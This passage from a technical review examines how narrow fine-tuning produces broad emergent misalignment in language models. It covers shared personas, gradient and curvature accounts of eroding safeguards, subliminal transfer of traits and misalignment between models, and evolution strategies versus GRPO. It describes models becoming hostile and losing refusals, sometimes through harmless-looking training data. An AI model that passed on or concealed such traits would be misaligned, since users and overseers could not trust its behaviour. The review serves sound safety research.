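Both could be right, because they concern different models and the Olmo comparison allows only one direction per dataset. If two features matter, one dataset might strengthen both equally, giving the direction (1, 1), while another strengthens one and weakens the other, giving (1, −1). Those directions are perpendicular even though both datasets change the same two features. A code model's misaligned answers may also look more like code, which would change the measured direction for reasons unrelated to misalignment. A better test would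 compare subspaces of several dimensions in the same model after training on code and on advice.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* provides further evidence against a single fixed character. It measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, in 104 fine-tuned models, and scored each change from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible). When two models had identical scores on the usual eight questions, their scores on the behaviour where they differed most were still typically 0.28 apart, while repeated measurements of one model differed by about 0.07. This fits the mixture of related characters that OpenAI's results suggested for GPT-4o.

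*Not Magical* gives another argument against the persona explanation. When the original models were told to be evil instead of being fine-tuned, the correlation between distance and evil averaged only −0.08. But this average hides strong correlations in opposite directions, +0.69 in Gemma and −0.66 in Olmo. Fine-tuning Olmo on insecure code gave almost the same correlation, −0.65.

A shared persona can also produce larger changes on prompts closer to the fine-tuning data. In the three-feature example, the persona accounts for most of the spillover, but the answer to another medical question still changes more than the answer to a code question because the medical question also shares the training topic. An instruction to be evil applies to every prompt, whereas training strengthens the persona through particular prompts, so we would expect their effects to differ even if both used the same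 feature.

### A character, a format or common tokens

One hypothesis is that narrow training attaches the new behaviour to the chat-template tokens, the few fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. These tokens appear in every training example and every test question, so the behaviour would reappear whenever the model is about to answer as an assistant. In that case, researchers looking for a shared character could be overlooking a much simpler feature that the inputs have in common.

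The kernel shows how this could work. If we add a template feature with an activity of 2 on every input, the medical training input becomes (3, 1, 0, 2), and a code question that doesn't activate the persona becomes (0, 0, 1, 2). The template feature raises the spillover share for this question from 0 to 4/14, or about 0.29.

The three candidates lead to different expectations.

| What the inputs share | Questions that should change most | If the training data change format |
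|---|---|---|
| A character | Those whose answers depend on the speaker's attitudes | Little difference if the character still comes across |
| A prompt format or task | Those that ask for a similar kind of answer | The effect moves to questions in the new format |
| Common tokens | All questions with those tokens, about equally | Little difference if the tokens stay the same |

The original team's base-model result gives the token hypothesis some support, because misalignment was far more common when the chat format labelled the speaker "Assistant" than when it used "User_2". But these labels also identify who is speaking, so the result is compatible with a shared character too. A better test would replace the template tokens, during or after training, with unfamiliar ones that mark the same roles.

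*Not Magical* added random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions and found that the average evil score varied by 51 to 74 points between versions of the same question. Distance from the training data barely predicted these differences, with correlations between −0.12 and −0.06. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's earlier scores predicted them better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but this method requires fine-tuning the model first.

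Common tokens can't explain why some questions bring out much more misalignment than others, because the tokens are present in all of them. They also don't explain why the change is harmful. For 12 of its 13 datasets, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* trained comparison models with the same prompts, format and template but good answers, and misalignment barely increased in those models. The harmful change must therefore depend on the answers.

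However, training on harmless answers can still cause misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested models trained on chemistry answers from a public question site. Even the highest-voted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted ones caused more. Good answers written by people may differ from a chat model's usual answers in ways that weaken its earlier training.

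Askin and colleagues separated the effect of the prompts from the effect of what the model was taught more directly, using distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher model's word probabilities. They kept the prompts fixed and changed the teacher. The student's answers to medical tutoring questions were misaligned 62% to 65% of the time when the teacher was misaligned on medical tutoring, and 5% to 9% of the time when the teacher was misaligned on sports summaries. The source of the answers in the training data made little difference.

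The students were trained on the same prompts, so distance from those prompts can't explain why their results differed. In the spillover formula, changing the teacher changes the output error e, which determines what the student learns from each prompt. Similarity between prompts affects how much of that learning carries over to other prompts.

On this evidence, task and format help determine where misalignment appears, and the training answers determine what kind of behaviour spreads. A shared character is still the best explanation for why training on advice about money can make a model hostile on other subjects. The template tokens may help the change reach every conversation, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

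### What prediction can show about the update rule

Distance predicts where misalignment will appear within a model better than it predicts how much there will be. In the eight-behaviour benchmark, the average change ranged from 0.565 in one Mistral model to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. The Qwen result may partly reflect the training method, because the adapters could not change some of the components that carry information between words.

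The same training example can also matter more to one model than to another. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each example of bad advice contributed to misalignment. Removing the most influential 20% of bad career advice lowered the misalignment rate from 45% to about 40%, while removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. The estimates worked best on the model that produced them. The estimates used gradients from a model that was already misaligned, so they explain misalignment after it occurs rather than predict it.

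All these studies trained their models with gradient descent. They show that overlap in the original model matters under that rule, but they cannot show that it would matter under another. In the three-feature example, the medical and code inputs are 0.1 apart whichever rule is used, but the topic-only rule produces no spillover between them.

A negative correlation under a new rule would also be inconclusive. The topic-only rule would still change answers to other medical questions more than answers to code questions, so misalignment would still fall with distance. A useful comparison would train copies of the same model with each rule until they perform the narrow task equally well, then measure how quickly misalignment falls with distance.

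## Evidence from gradients and curvature

The best support for the update-rule account comes from studies that measure or calculate how a training update affects unrelated behaviour, rather than comparing models before and after training.

### The first training step

Nadaf measured how the very first step of narrow training would affect answers to unrelated questions. Each test question had one fixed misaligned answer and one fixed aligned answer of similar length. The margin for a question is

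m = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)

so a rise in m favours the misaligned answer. Adam's first step uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient of the loss L, so by the first-order formula its effect on the margin is proportional to

push = −∇m · sign(∇L)

Nadaf computed this push for insecure code and for the same code framed as teaching material. Insecure code pushed the margin up harder in 69% of the 75 question groups, and the average difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. The push also predicted how the margin later changed in training, with a correlation between 0.77 and 0.80, which accounts for about 60% of the variation between groups. This relationship was present after 20 steps and had hardly changed by step 375.

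However, the difference between the two framings was only about 7% of the push they had in common. Their readings correlated at 0.99 across the question groups, so a reading from the teaching version would forecast the effects of insecure code almost as well. The forecast mostly identifies questions whose answers are easy to shift.

Nadaf also compared the direction of the first step for several kinds of training data. A cosine of 0 would mean the step had no effect on the margin.

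| Source of the first step | Cosine with the margin's gradient |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.000003 |
| Insecure code | 0.019 |
| Harmless chat | 0.023 |
| Insecure code with prompts and answers scrambled | 0.032 |

Every training step on real text favoured the misaligned answers far more than a random step did, which seems to fit the indiscriminate side effect that the update-rule account predicts. Harmless chat had a larger effect than insecure code, so this effect can't explain why insecure code is the data that makes models hostile. On the same measure, the finished weight changes of three misaligned models scored five to seven times lower than a first step on insecure code. In the insecure-code experiment on this model, the judged answers did not separate the two framings either. The measurement shows that a step on one subject affects answers on others from the start, but it is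 a poor guide to which data will cause misalignment.

### Tracing harmful answers to training examples

Reddy and colleagues looked for the same connection by comparing the gradients of training examples with the gradients of harmful answers. For insecure code, they found match rates of 60% in Qwen and 86.5% in Mistral, but they measured these on models already trained on that code. When they repeated the test on the original models, as a control in the paper's appendix, the rates fell to 55% and 43%, where chance is 50%.

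So most of the overlap in Mistral appeared during training. A kernel computed from these gradients before training would have predicted that secure code spreads hostility slightly more than insecure code. The test used only the last four blocks of each network and may have missed some overlap present at the start, because single-layer adapters cause emergent misalignment most effectively in the central layers. But a weak signal at the start is also consistent with Nadaf's small difference between framings.

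The signal does not always carry over between models. With the misaligned Mistral model's gradients, insecure code was still more similar than secure code to harmful answers written by the misaligned Qwen model 83% of the time. With Qwen's gradients and Mistral's answers, the figure was 25%, so secure code was usually more similar to the harmful answers.

Gradient similarity has been more useful for finding ordinary data that weakens safeguards. Reddy and colleagues took Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 fine-tuning examples, and removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. They trained small models on the rest and attacked them with text designed to make them comply with harmful requests. The attacks succeeded 37% of the time on a Qwen model, compared with 48% after training on the full collection. When a language model filtered the examples by judging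 their text instead, the rate was 47%. Gradient filtering also made Llama and Olmo models harder to attack, although all the gradients came from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model.

This intervention on the training data is stronger evidence than a correlation. It shows that gradients contain information about side effects that a judge doesn't get from the text. But it concerns resistance to attacks, which models can lose without becoming hostile.

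### How curvature could erode safeguards

Springer and colleagues also study the loss of safeguards rather than emergent misalignment. Their theorem gives conditions under which curvature causes training that looks harmless at first to remove a model's safeguards.

Let Δθ be the change in the parameters since fine-tuning began. The theory measures harm as the fall in the average log-probability of ideal answers, such as refusals of dangerous requests. It assumes that the original model already gives every ideal answer its ideal probability. No small change can then improve on the original, and the harm starts with a squared term:

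harm ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the answer probabilities are to parameter changes in each direction. The theorem's first condition is that a few directions account for almost all of this sensitivity. These directions span the sensitive subspace, and P is the projection onto it.

The gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start of training is g, and the loss's matrix of second derivatives is H, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. The second condition, initial orthogonality, is that Pg is close to zero, so training starts almost perpendicular to the sensitive subspace. The third, curvature coupling, is that F^½PHg has a length of at least γ. This means the training path bends towards the sensitive subspace, and γ is the minimum strength of the bend, weighted by how much safety depends on each direction.

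With very small steps, the path after training time t (the number of steps times the step size) is

Δθ ≈ −t g + (t²/2) H g

The first term is the initial direction, which has almost no component in the sensitive subspace. The second is the bend. Weighted by sensitivity, the drift into the subspace is therefore at least about γt²/2, and the harm is half its square:

harm ≈ ½ (γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴/8

Suppose, for example, that the task depends on a parameter x and safety on a parameter s. Both start at 0, and the fine-tuning loss is −x − 0.2xs. At first, only a change in x lowers the loss. Once x has grown, raising s lowers the loss too. If F is 100 for s and 0 for x, then γ = √100 × 0.2 = 2.

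| Training time t | x | s | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00005 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.0008 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.016 | 0.013 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.064 | 0.20 |

Doubling the training time doubles x, quadruples s and multiplies the harm by 16. Springer and colleagues suggest that this is why safeguards can seem to fail suddenly after several harmless-looking steps.

Curvature coupling can cause this kind of harm but does not guarantee it. The proof that the harm is inevitable under the three conditions has a gap in its last step, where the formula for harm leaves out terms of order t³, which are larger than t⁴ when t is small. If safety in the example depended on s − 0.1x² instead of on s alone, all three conditions would still hold, with the same γ. But the path would closely follow the curve s = 0.1x², along which safety does not change, so the t⁴ harm would cancel.

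The experiments test only parts of the theory. The team fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, with adapters and with full training, and scored their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. Some of the results were:

| Training data | Qwen, adapter | Qwen, full | Llama, adapter | Llama, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
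| 100 maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Fine-tuning the Qwen model on a hundred maths problems increased its harmfulness nearly as much as fine-tuning it on bad medical advice. The Llama model, which was trained with an adapter, had harmfulness scores marginally below its starting value after training on maths or summaries. This contradicts the paper's claim that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

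The team also applied the formula for harm to each model's final weight change, using an approximate F. The result separated most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones in full fine-tuning, but not with adapters. In both cases, the final weight change can't show whether curvature caused it. The team did not measure γ or check the growth with t² and t⁴, because the second-order calculation was too expensive. They found that F was concentrated in a few directions, as the first condition requires. But they estimated F from 100 answers, and if each answer supplied one gradient, the estimate could have had at most 100 sensitive directions, whatever the true F was.

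### Whether the theorem is about gradient descent

The argument for drift uses very little about gradient descent. It needs only a smooth path. Suppose some other rule moves the parameters with velocity v, which depends smoothly on where they are, and let V be the matrix of derivatives of v. The same expansion gives

Δθ ≈ t v + (t²/2) V v

Every such rule has its own bend, (t²/2)Vv. For gradient descent, v is −g and Vv is Hg. For a rule that multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix M, Vv is MHMg. H depends on the model and the training data, and M depends on the rule, so the strength of the coupling depends on all three. A brain-like rule could have a weaker or stronger bend than gradient descent.

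In the example, a rule that changes s at a tenth of the normal speed reduces the drift to a tenth and the harm to a hundredth. A sign-based rule ignores the size of the gradient, so once the first step has moved x slightly above 0, it moves s as fast as x, even though the gradient for s is tiny. By the time x reaches 0.1, s has nearly reached 0.1 as well, instead of the 0.001 it would reach under gradient descent. The harm is then about 0.5, roughly 10,000 times what gradient descent would cause. Adam's averaging would reduce this harm only if the weak gradients kept changing sign.

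The theorem gives a plausible reason to expect side effects from training on harmless data, but no reason to think that only gradient descent produces them.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025, a model's behaviour changes after training on data that seems unrelated to that behaviour. A teacher model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, writes lists of numbers. The researchers remove anything that refers to the trait and train a student model on the rest. The teacher and student both start as copies of the same model. When asked for its favourite animal after training, the student is more likely to say the owl.

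A theorem from that work explains how this could happen. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same parameters and that learning the trait has changed the teacher's by a small amount δ. On any input x′, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by J(x′)δ, where J(x′) again lists the sensitivity of the output to each parameter. If the student takes one step of gradient descent to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

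Δθ = η J(x′)ᵀ J(x′) δ

with constant factors absorbed into η. The movement in the teacher's direction is proportional to

δ · Δθ = η (J(x′)δ)²

Because a square can't be negative, the student moves towards the teacher, or at worst stays at the same distance along that direction, whatever the input is about. If δ came from a small gradient step on the trait, then to a first approximation the student's step also can't raise the student's loss on the trait.

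For example, suppose that one weight controls a model's liking for owls and another controls its choice of numbers. Raising the owl weight by 1 also happens to shift the numbers by 0.1, while raising the number weight by 1 shifts them by 1. If the teacher's owl weight has been raised by 1, a student trained on the teacher's numbers takes a step proportional to 0.1 × (0.1, 1) = (0.01, 0.1), so its own owl weight rises slightly. In a student with different starting parameters, raising the owl weight by 1 might shift the numbers by −0.1, and training on the same numbers would then lower that weight.

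The guarantee also holds for some other update rules. If teacher and student both multiply their gradients by the same fixed positive definite matrix M, the M in the student's step cancels the one in the teacher's, and the student's loss on the trait still can't rise. The loss can rise if the two use different matrices.

The theorem covers only one small step from the shared starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that a larger change in the teacher gives the student a clearer signal at first but can make later steps less reliable. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) followed training over multiple steps in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The gradient for imitating the teacher kept pointing partly in the same direction as the gradient for learning the digits, which helped the student acquire the teacher's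 ability.

Digit-recognition networks give the clearest case of spillover without shared meaning. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) studies a network with ordinary outputs for the ten digits and extra "ghost" outputs. The teacher is trained to recognise digits using only the ordinary outputs. The student then learns to copy the teacher's ghost outputs on random noise. It becomes able to recognise real digits without having seen one, but only if it started with the same parameters as the teacher. The paper explains the result with an influence kernel and traces the transfer to the layers that both sets of outputs share, so internal features still matter even though the noise has no meaning.

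### How traits travel between language models

In language models, subliminal learning also seems to depend on a representation of the trait. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, which shifted its activations in a consistent direction. Training a student model on numbers the teacher wrote shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. Undoing the shift along that direction removed more than half of the student's new preference. When the team removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference.

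The same study also tested 16 animals. The effect of adding an animal's direction to the original model predicted fairly well whether the preference would transfer through numbers, and preferences for four animals whose directions had no effect did not transfer at all. The student learned to reproduce even shifts along random directions, but this changed no recognisable trait. The update could therefore install a meaningless direction, but changing a preference required a direction the model already used for preferences. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that preferences related to the teacher's often rise along with it, which suggests that the student's existing concepts shape what it learns from the numbers.

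Askin and colleagues passed misalignment between models in a similar way. They misaligned Llama teachers with narrow training, then trained students on harmless material under the teachers' supervision. The original model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, and the teachers did so 83.3% of the time.

| How the student learned | Varied everyday prompts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
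| Matched the teacher's word probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| Wrote its own answers, which the teacher scored | 67.2% | 24.5% |

Maths transmitted much less misalignment, although its dataset had more than six times as many examples. Training on maths still raised the misalignment rate well above the original model's. Even solutions from the dataset's own answer key had some effect, producing a rate of 21.8% when students learned the misaligned teacher's word probabilities for them.

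A model can also pass on a trait through scores alone. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a judge model with a trait ranks a student model's attempts at an unrelated task, and the student never sees any text from the judge. To first order, the update rule gives the student the trait if the judge tends to give higher scores to attempts that would become more likely if the student acquired the trait.

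### When subliminal learning fails

For some time, a shared starting point seemed necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains why. If a model encodes a preference as an arbitrary pattern of numbers, only a model with the same internal structure can decode it. The paper uses the same idea to explain why shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the effect in earlier experiments.

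In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since found transfer without shared starting weights. They used versions of Pythia, a family of small open models, that differ in their starting weights or in the order of their original training data. They trained students on number lists across many settings and counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

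| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer without a shared starting point occurs but is usually small. It may be possible partly because the teacher's numbers are less arbitrary than they look. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. In Pythia, 40% to 92% of the effect remained, but in OLMo, another family of open models, only 5% to 36% did.

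A shared starting point is also not enough for a preference to transfer. When the teacher and student started from the same parameters, taken from early in Pythia's original training, the teacher passed on very little of its preference, even though it had fully learned it. Transfer increased sharply when the starting parameters came from later in training. This is consistent with the one-step theorem, which guarantees the direction of the student's movement but not its size. The size depends on features that develop during the original training.

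Subliminal learning can also fail when the test context differs from the training context. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, and included Qwen's standard opening instruction in every example. With one size of adapter, the student's answers mentioned wolves 50% of the time when the test used the same instruction and 13% when it used none, compared with 9% for the original model. For cats and eagles, switching on the adapter only at the word "Qwen" in that instruction restored most of the effect. This supports the idea that training can attach a behaviour to tokens that appear in every example, at least for subliminal traits.

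In the same study, transfer peaked at an intermediate adapter rank (8 for cats and 64 for eagles) and disappeared when all parameters were trained. As in Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code experiment, training more parameters did not mean more spillover.

Changing the optimiser is a rare way to test the update rule. Blank and colleagues trained students on the same data from the same starting model. Students trained with Adam acquired the trait, but those trained with plain gradient descent did not, even though they reached a similarly low training loss. The team traced the failure to a small fraction of adapter parameters with very large gradients, which dominated the updates. When they froze the tenth of the parameters that Adam would have slowed down most and gave the rest a uniform step size, the students acquired the trait.

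Tang and colleagues' results weaken this evidence that the update rule changes how far training spreads when the narrow task is learned equally well. They got transfer with plain gradient descent in Pythia, even when they trained all the parameters, using a much higher learning rate than Adam needs. Blank and colleagues tried another group's settings for plain gradient descent and could not reproduce that group's success. The models differ greatly in size, and Tang's had no training as assistants, so both results may be right. The choice of optimiser can clearly make transfer easier or harder to produce, but it is less clear that gradient descent and Adam would still differ after equally careful tuning on the same model.

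## Changing how a language model is trained

Adam and plain gradient descent both use a gradient computed by backpropagation. A more drastic test is to train the same pretrained model without any gradient. For large language models, the best-studied way to do this is evolution strategies (ES).

### Evolution strategies step by step

ES needs only a way to score a model's answers. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, were the first to use it on all the weights of models with billions of parameters. Each step of their method works like this:

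1. Make 30 copies of the model and add a small random amount to every weight in each copy.
2. Have each copy attempt the training problems, and give the whole copy one score, such as the share it gets right.
3. Subtract the average score from each copy's score and divide by the standard deviation, so that good copies get positive numbers and bad copies get negative ones.
4. Average the 30 random changes, using these numbers as weights, and add a small multiple of the result to the original model.

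If εᵢ is the random change to copy i, zᵢ its standardised score, N the number of copies and α the step size, the update is

Δθ = (α/N) (z₁ε₁ + z₂ε₂ + … + z_N ε_N)

The three-feature example shows what this does. The medical training example activates the persona, medicine and code features at (3, 1, 0), so only the persona and medicine weights affect its score. Suppose there are just three copies:

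| Random change to (persona, medicine, code) weights | Effect on score | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | +3 | 1.39 |
| (−1, 1, 0) | −2 | −0.93 |
| (0, −1, −1) | −1 | −0.46 |

The weighted average is (0.77, −0.15, 0.62). The persona weight rises, as it would under gradient descent. But the medicine weight falls slightly, although raising it would improve the score, and the code weight rises, although it has no effect on the score. Both errors arise by chance because the sample is small. With many more copies, the average would approach (0.95, 0.32, 0), which is the direction of the gradient.

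This method updates each weight using only that weight's own random changes and the copies' scores, with one score for all the weights in a copy. This is similar to theories in which the brain broadcasts a single reward signal to many synapses, and each synapse combines it with a record of its own recent activity. The resemblance is only partial, because a brain can't test 30 copies of itself from the same starting point.

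### Signal and noise

When the score changes steadily in one direction, ES moves the model by α along that direction at each step, on average. In every other direction, the random changes are unrelated to the scores, so they tend to cancel. Thirty copies are too few for them to cancel completely, which leaves a random movement of about α/√30, or 0.18α, in each of those directions.

That is small for any one direction, but a model with 4 billion weights has 4 billion directions. Together, the random movements have a length of about 11,500α, compared with α for the useful part. Over many steps the useful part grows faster, because it keeps pointing the same way while the random movements partly cancel. After 100 steps, the random part would still be more than 1,000 times as long as the useful part.

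Real scores don't change steadily in one direction, so ES follows a slightly different target. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, describe it as a smoothed score, the average over all the models that random changes of size σ could produce:

F_σ(θ) = average of F(θ + σε)

Without the standardisation, the expected ES update points exactly along the gradient of this smoothed score, so on average ES behaves like plain gradient descent on a smoothed version of the same problem. In the spillover formula, M is still the identity matrix, and the expected spillover share in the three-feature example is still 0.90. To a first approximation, then, there is no reason to expect less spillover from shared features when ES replaces backpropagation.

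ES can improve a model even when every copy is worse than the original. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on small Sudoku puzzles. Partway through training, almost none of the copies beat the model they came from, yet the model kept improving. In a space with billions of dimensions, all the random changes have nearly the same length, so they do about the same amount of general damage. Standardising the scores removes this common loss and leaves the differences that show which directions help. Smaller random changes produced some better copies but slowed learning. Moving towards only the best of the 30 copies also worked less well than averaging them.

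### Similar accuracy, different side effects

In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan compared ES with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, eight in this study. GRPO standardises their scores much as ES does, then uses backpropagation to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. ES learns from the same kind of score but, unlike GRPO, doesn't calculate how each weight contributed to it.

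The team trained all the weights of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on four tasks: Countdown arithmetic puzzles, mathematics, chemistry and yes-or-no reading questions. Each task had 200 training problems. In single-task runs, 300 steps of ES led to scores 1.5 to 5.2 points higher than GRPO. When the model learned the tasks one after another, 300 steps per task made it forget earlier ones, so the team used 100 steps for the main comparison.

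| After training | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the weight change, one task | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| Length of the weight change, four tasks | 173.00 | 1.84 |
| Weights almost unchanged, four tasks | 2.1% | 87.7% |
| General knowledge test (77.5% before training) | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| Instruction-following test (79.7% before training) | 81.9% | 78.4% |
| Off-task drift divided by on-task drift | 0.53 | 0.23 |

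At the four stages, the ES change was 87 to 107 times as long as the GRPO change, and the two were nearly perpendicular. The random-walk theory predicts the lengths very well. If noise accounts for almost all the movement, the length after T steps in a model with d weights should be

α √(T d / N)

With the team's step size of 0.00075, 30 copies and 4 billion weights, this gives 86.6 after 100 steps and 173.2 after 400, within 1% of the measured values.

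The team also took weighted averages of the ES and GRPO models' weights and tested the resulting models. Accuracy changed smoothly between the two solutions, with no drop along the way, so the solutions are connected. The intermediate models would probably have failed if the methods had found incompatible solutions. Most of the distance between the solutions seems to lie in directions that hardly affect the trained tasks.

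To measure drift, Hoy and colleagues calculated the KL divergence between the model's answers before and after each stage. They divided the average drift on the three other tasks by the drift on the task being trained. A ratio of 0 would mean that only the trained task changed, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the other tasks changed just as much on average. The ratios were 0.53 for ES and 0.23 for GRPO, with standard deviations of 0.41 and 0.11 across three runs. The gap is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so these averages alone don't establish a difference between the two methods.

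The methods also didn't learn every task equally well in these runs. During the chemistry stage, average accuracy rose from 69.5% to 74.9% with ES, but only from 61.6% to 64.5% with GRPO. Countdown, the first task, allows a fairer comparison because both methods learned it well, with ES reaching 74.5% and GRPO 69.2%. The median drift on the other tasks was 56% of the on-task drift for ES and 10% for GRPO. ES probably does spread change more widely, but a single model and three runs are weak evidence of how much.

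If noise were the only cause of off-task drift, as in a pure random walk, drift on the reading questions should have grown in proportion to the number of steps before the model trained on them. It grew somewhat faster, from 0.13 to 0.36 to 0.55 over the first three stages. Some of the change may have come from what the tasks have in common, or from noise having a larger effect as it accumulated.

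These results support the prediction that changing the update rule changes how broad the effect is. They don't support the idea that gradient descent is unusually indiscriminate, because here the gradient-based method kept its changes closer to the task. The extra drift also isn't inevitable when learning without backpropagation. By the length formula, using 100 times as many copies would cut the random movement to a tenth, but each step would take 100 times as much computation.

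### Does moving far mean forgetting?

Most of the ES update may be noise, and Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* that this noise harms what the model already knows. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 Countdown problems and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a short passage. Under ES, the model had nearly stopped improving at Countdown by step 200, but its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that, to about 10% below its best level. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

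Abdi and colleagues attributed the forgetting to large, dense updates. After 500 steps, the ES model's weights had moved about 1,000 times as far as the GRPO model's. But distance and forgetting only rise together within one kind of run, so we can't conclude from these measurements that the distance caused the forgetting.

Ba and colleagues challenged that explanation in August 2026. They trained four models with ES and GRPO at matched computing cost. ES moved the models 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO, but they mostly kept their other skills. After training on school mathematics, the average accuracy of three models on five other tasks changed by between −0.5 and +1.5 points with ES. With GRPO it rose by 0.7 to 2.3 points. When a question counted as solved if any of 32 attempts was correct, average performance on the other tasks rose in all three models with ES and fell in all three with GRPO.

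They also tested which parts of the ES update matter by resetting every weight that had changed by less than a threshold. A threshold of 0.0015 undid 78% to 93% of the individual changes, but performance on the trained task stayed broadly stable, so most of the changes contributed little to what the models had learned.

Ba and colleagues suggest that the earlier model had overfitted its 200 training problems. This is plausible and would explain why the damage continued after learning had stopped. Accumulating noise would also explain it, since the random walk continues as long as training does. Varying the number of problems while keeping the number of steps fixed would help distinguish these explanations. Under either one, distance in weight space is a poor measure of spillover, because a long movement in directions that barely affect the answers can cause less spillover than a short movement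 in a direction that many answers depend on.

### Random guesses around a pretrained model

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, went further and removed the repeated updates. They added random noise to all the weights of a pretrained model and tested the result on a task, starting from the original weights each time. In models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the share of random changes that improved performance grew with model size. A change that helped with one task often hurt others. Gan and Isola concluded that large pretrained models are surrounded by a "thicket" of task experts.

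Gan and Isola's training method, RandOpt, makes up to 5,000 randomly altered copies of a pretrained model, keeps the 50 that score best on a small set of problems, and takes a majority vote among their answers. It performed about as well as GRPO and evolution strategies (ES) for the same amount of training computation. It failed on networks without pretraining and gave little benefit in very small models. Gan and Isola argue from these results that the choice of training method matters much less once a model has good representations.

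Part of the gain was superficial, so it supports the shared-representation account less strongly than it seems to. On a set of school mathematics problems, a 3-billion-parameter model gained 19.0 points because its answers were now in the format the marking program required, and 12.3 points because it got more answers right.

In October, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains without changing any weights (*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*). A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a raw score before choosing the next one. The researchers drew one random number for each word and added it to that word's score throughout the answer. Each set of random numbers produced a slightly different version of the same model. The researchers then selected the best versions and combined their answers by voting, as in RandOpt.

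On a set of competition mathematics problems, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for random weight changes with the same number of guesses. In another comparison, with 5,000 guesses each and the original test settings, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 model-task pairs. Voting alone was sometimes enough, as on Countdown, where a majority vote over the unmodified model's varied answers reached 92.1% and RandOpt reached 91.7%. In weaker models, choosing the best versions also mattered.

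So the gains are weak evidence that experts are hidden among the nearby weights. Dufour and colleagues show that varied answers, selection and voting can produce the same improvement without such experts, though they don't rule them out.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, offer an explanation closer to the steering-vector results on emergent misalignment. They trained one vector per layer and added it to that layer's activations for every input. This raised average accuracy across 18 models and 17 tasks from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for a rank-8 adapter. They think the base model already has most of the abilities that fine-tuning brings out, and that a random change to the weights can sometimes push it into a state that uses them.

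Keeping only the part of a trained adapter's effect that was the same for every input retained 85% of the gain on these tasks. The figure was 74% when the adapter had learned an arbitrary cipher or lookup table, which the base model could not have known. These results suggest that narrow training mostly selects existing behaviour, which would help explain why a small update could bring out a whole character. But both the vectors and the adapters were trained with backpropagation, so the experiment can't show that a learner trained another way would select the same behaviour.

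Random guessing could test that directly. When small random changes have the same typical size in every weight, their effects on two outputs vary together to the extent that the outputs' gradients overlap. Among the changes that raise the trained output by 1 unit, the average rise in another output equals the spillover share under plain gradient descent. Researchers could make thousands of small random changes to a model and check whether those that worsen its medical advice also tend to make it more hostile. If they do, the link exists in the pretrained model and doesn't depend on following a gradient. If they don't, that would count against the strong shared-representation account, provided researchers tried enough changes to detect a weak link.

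### Optimisers and schedules

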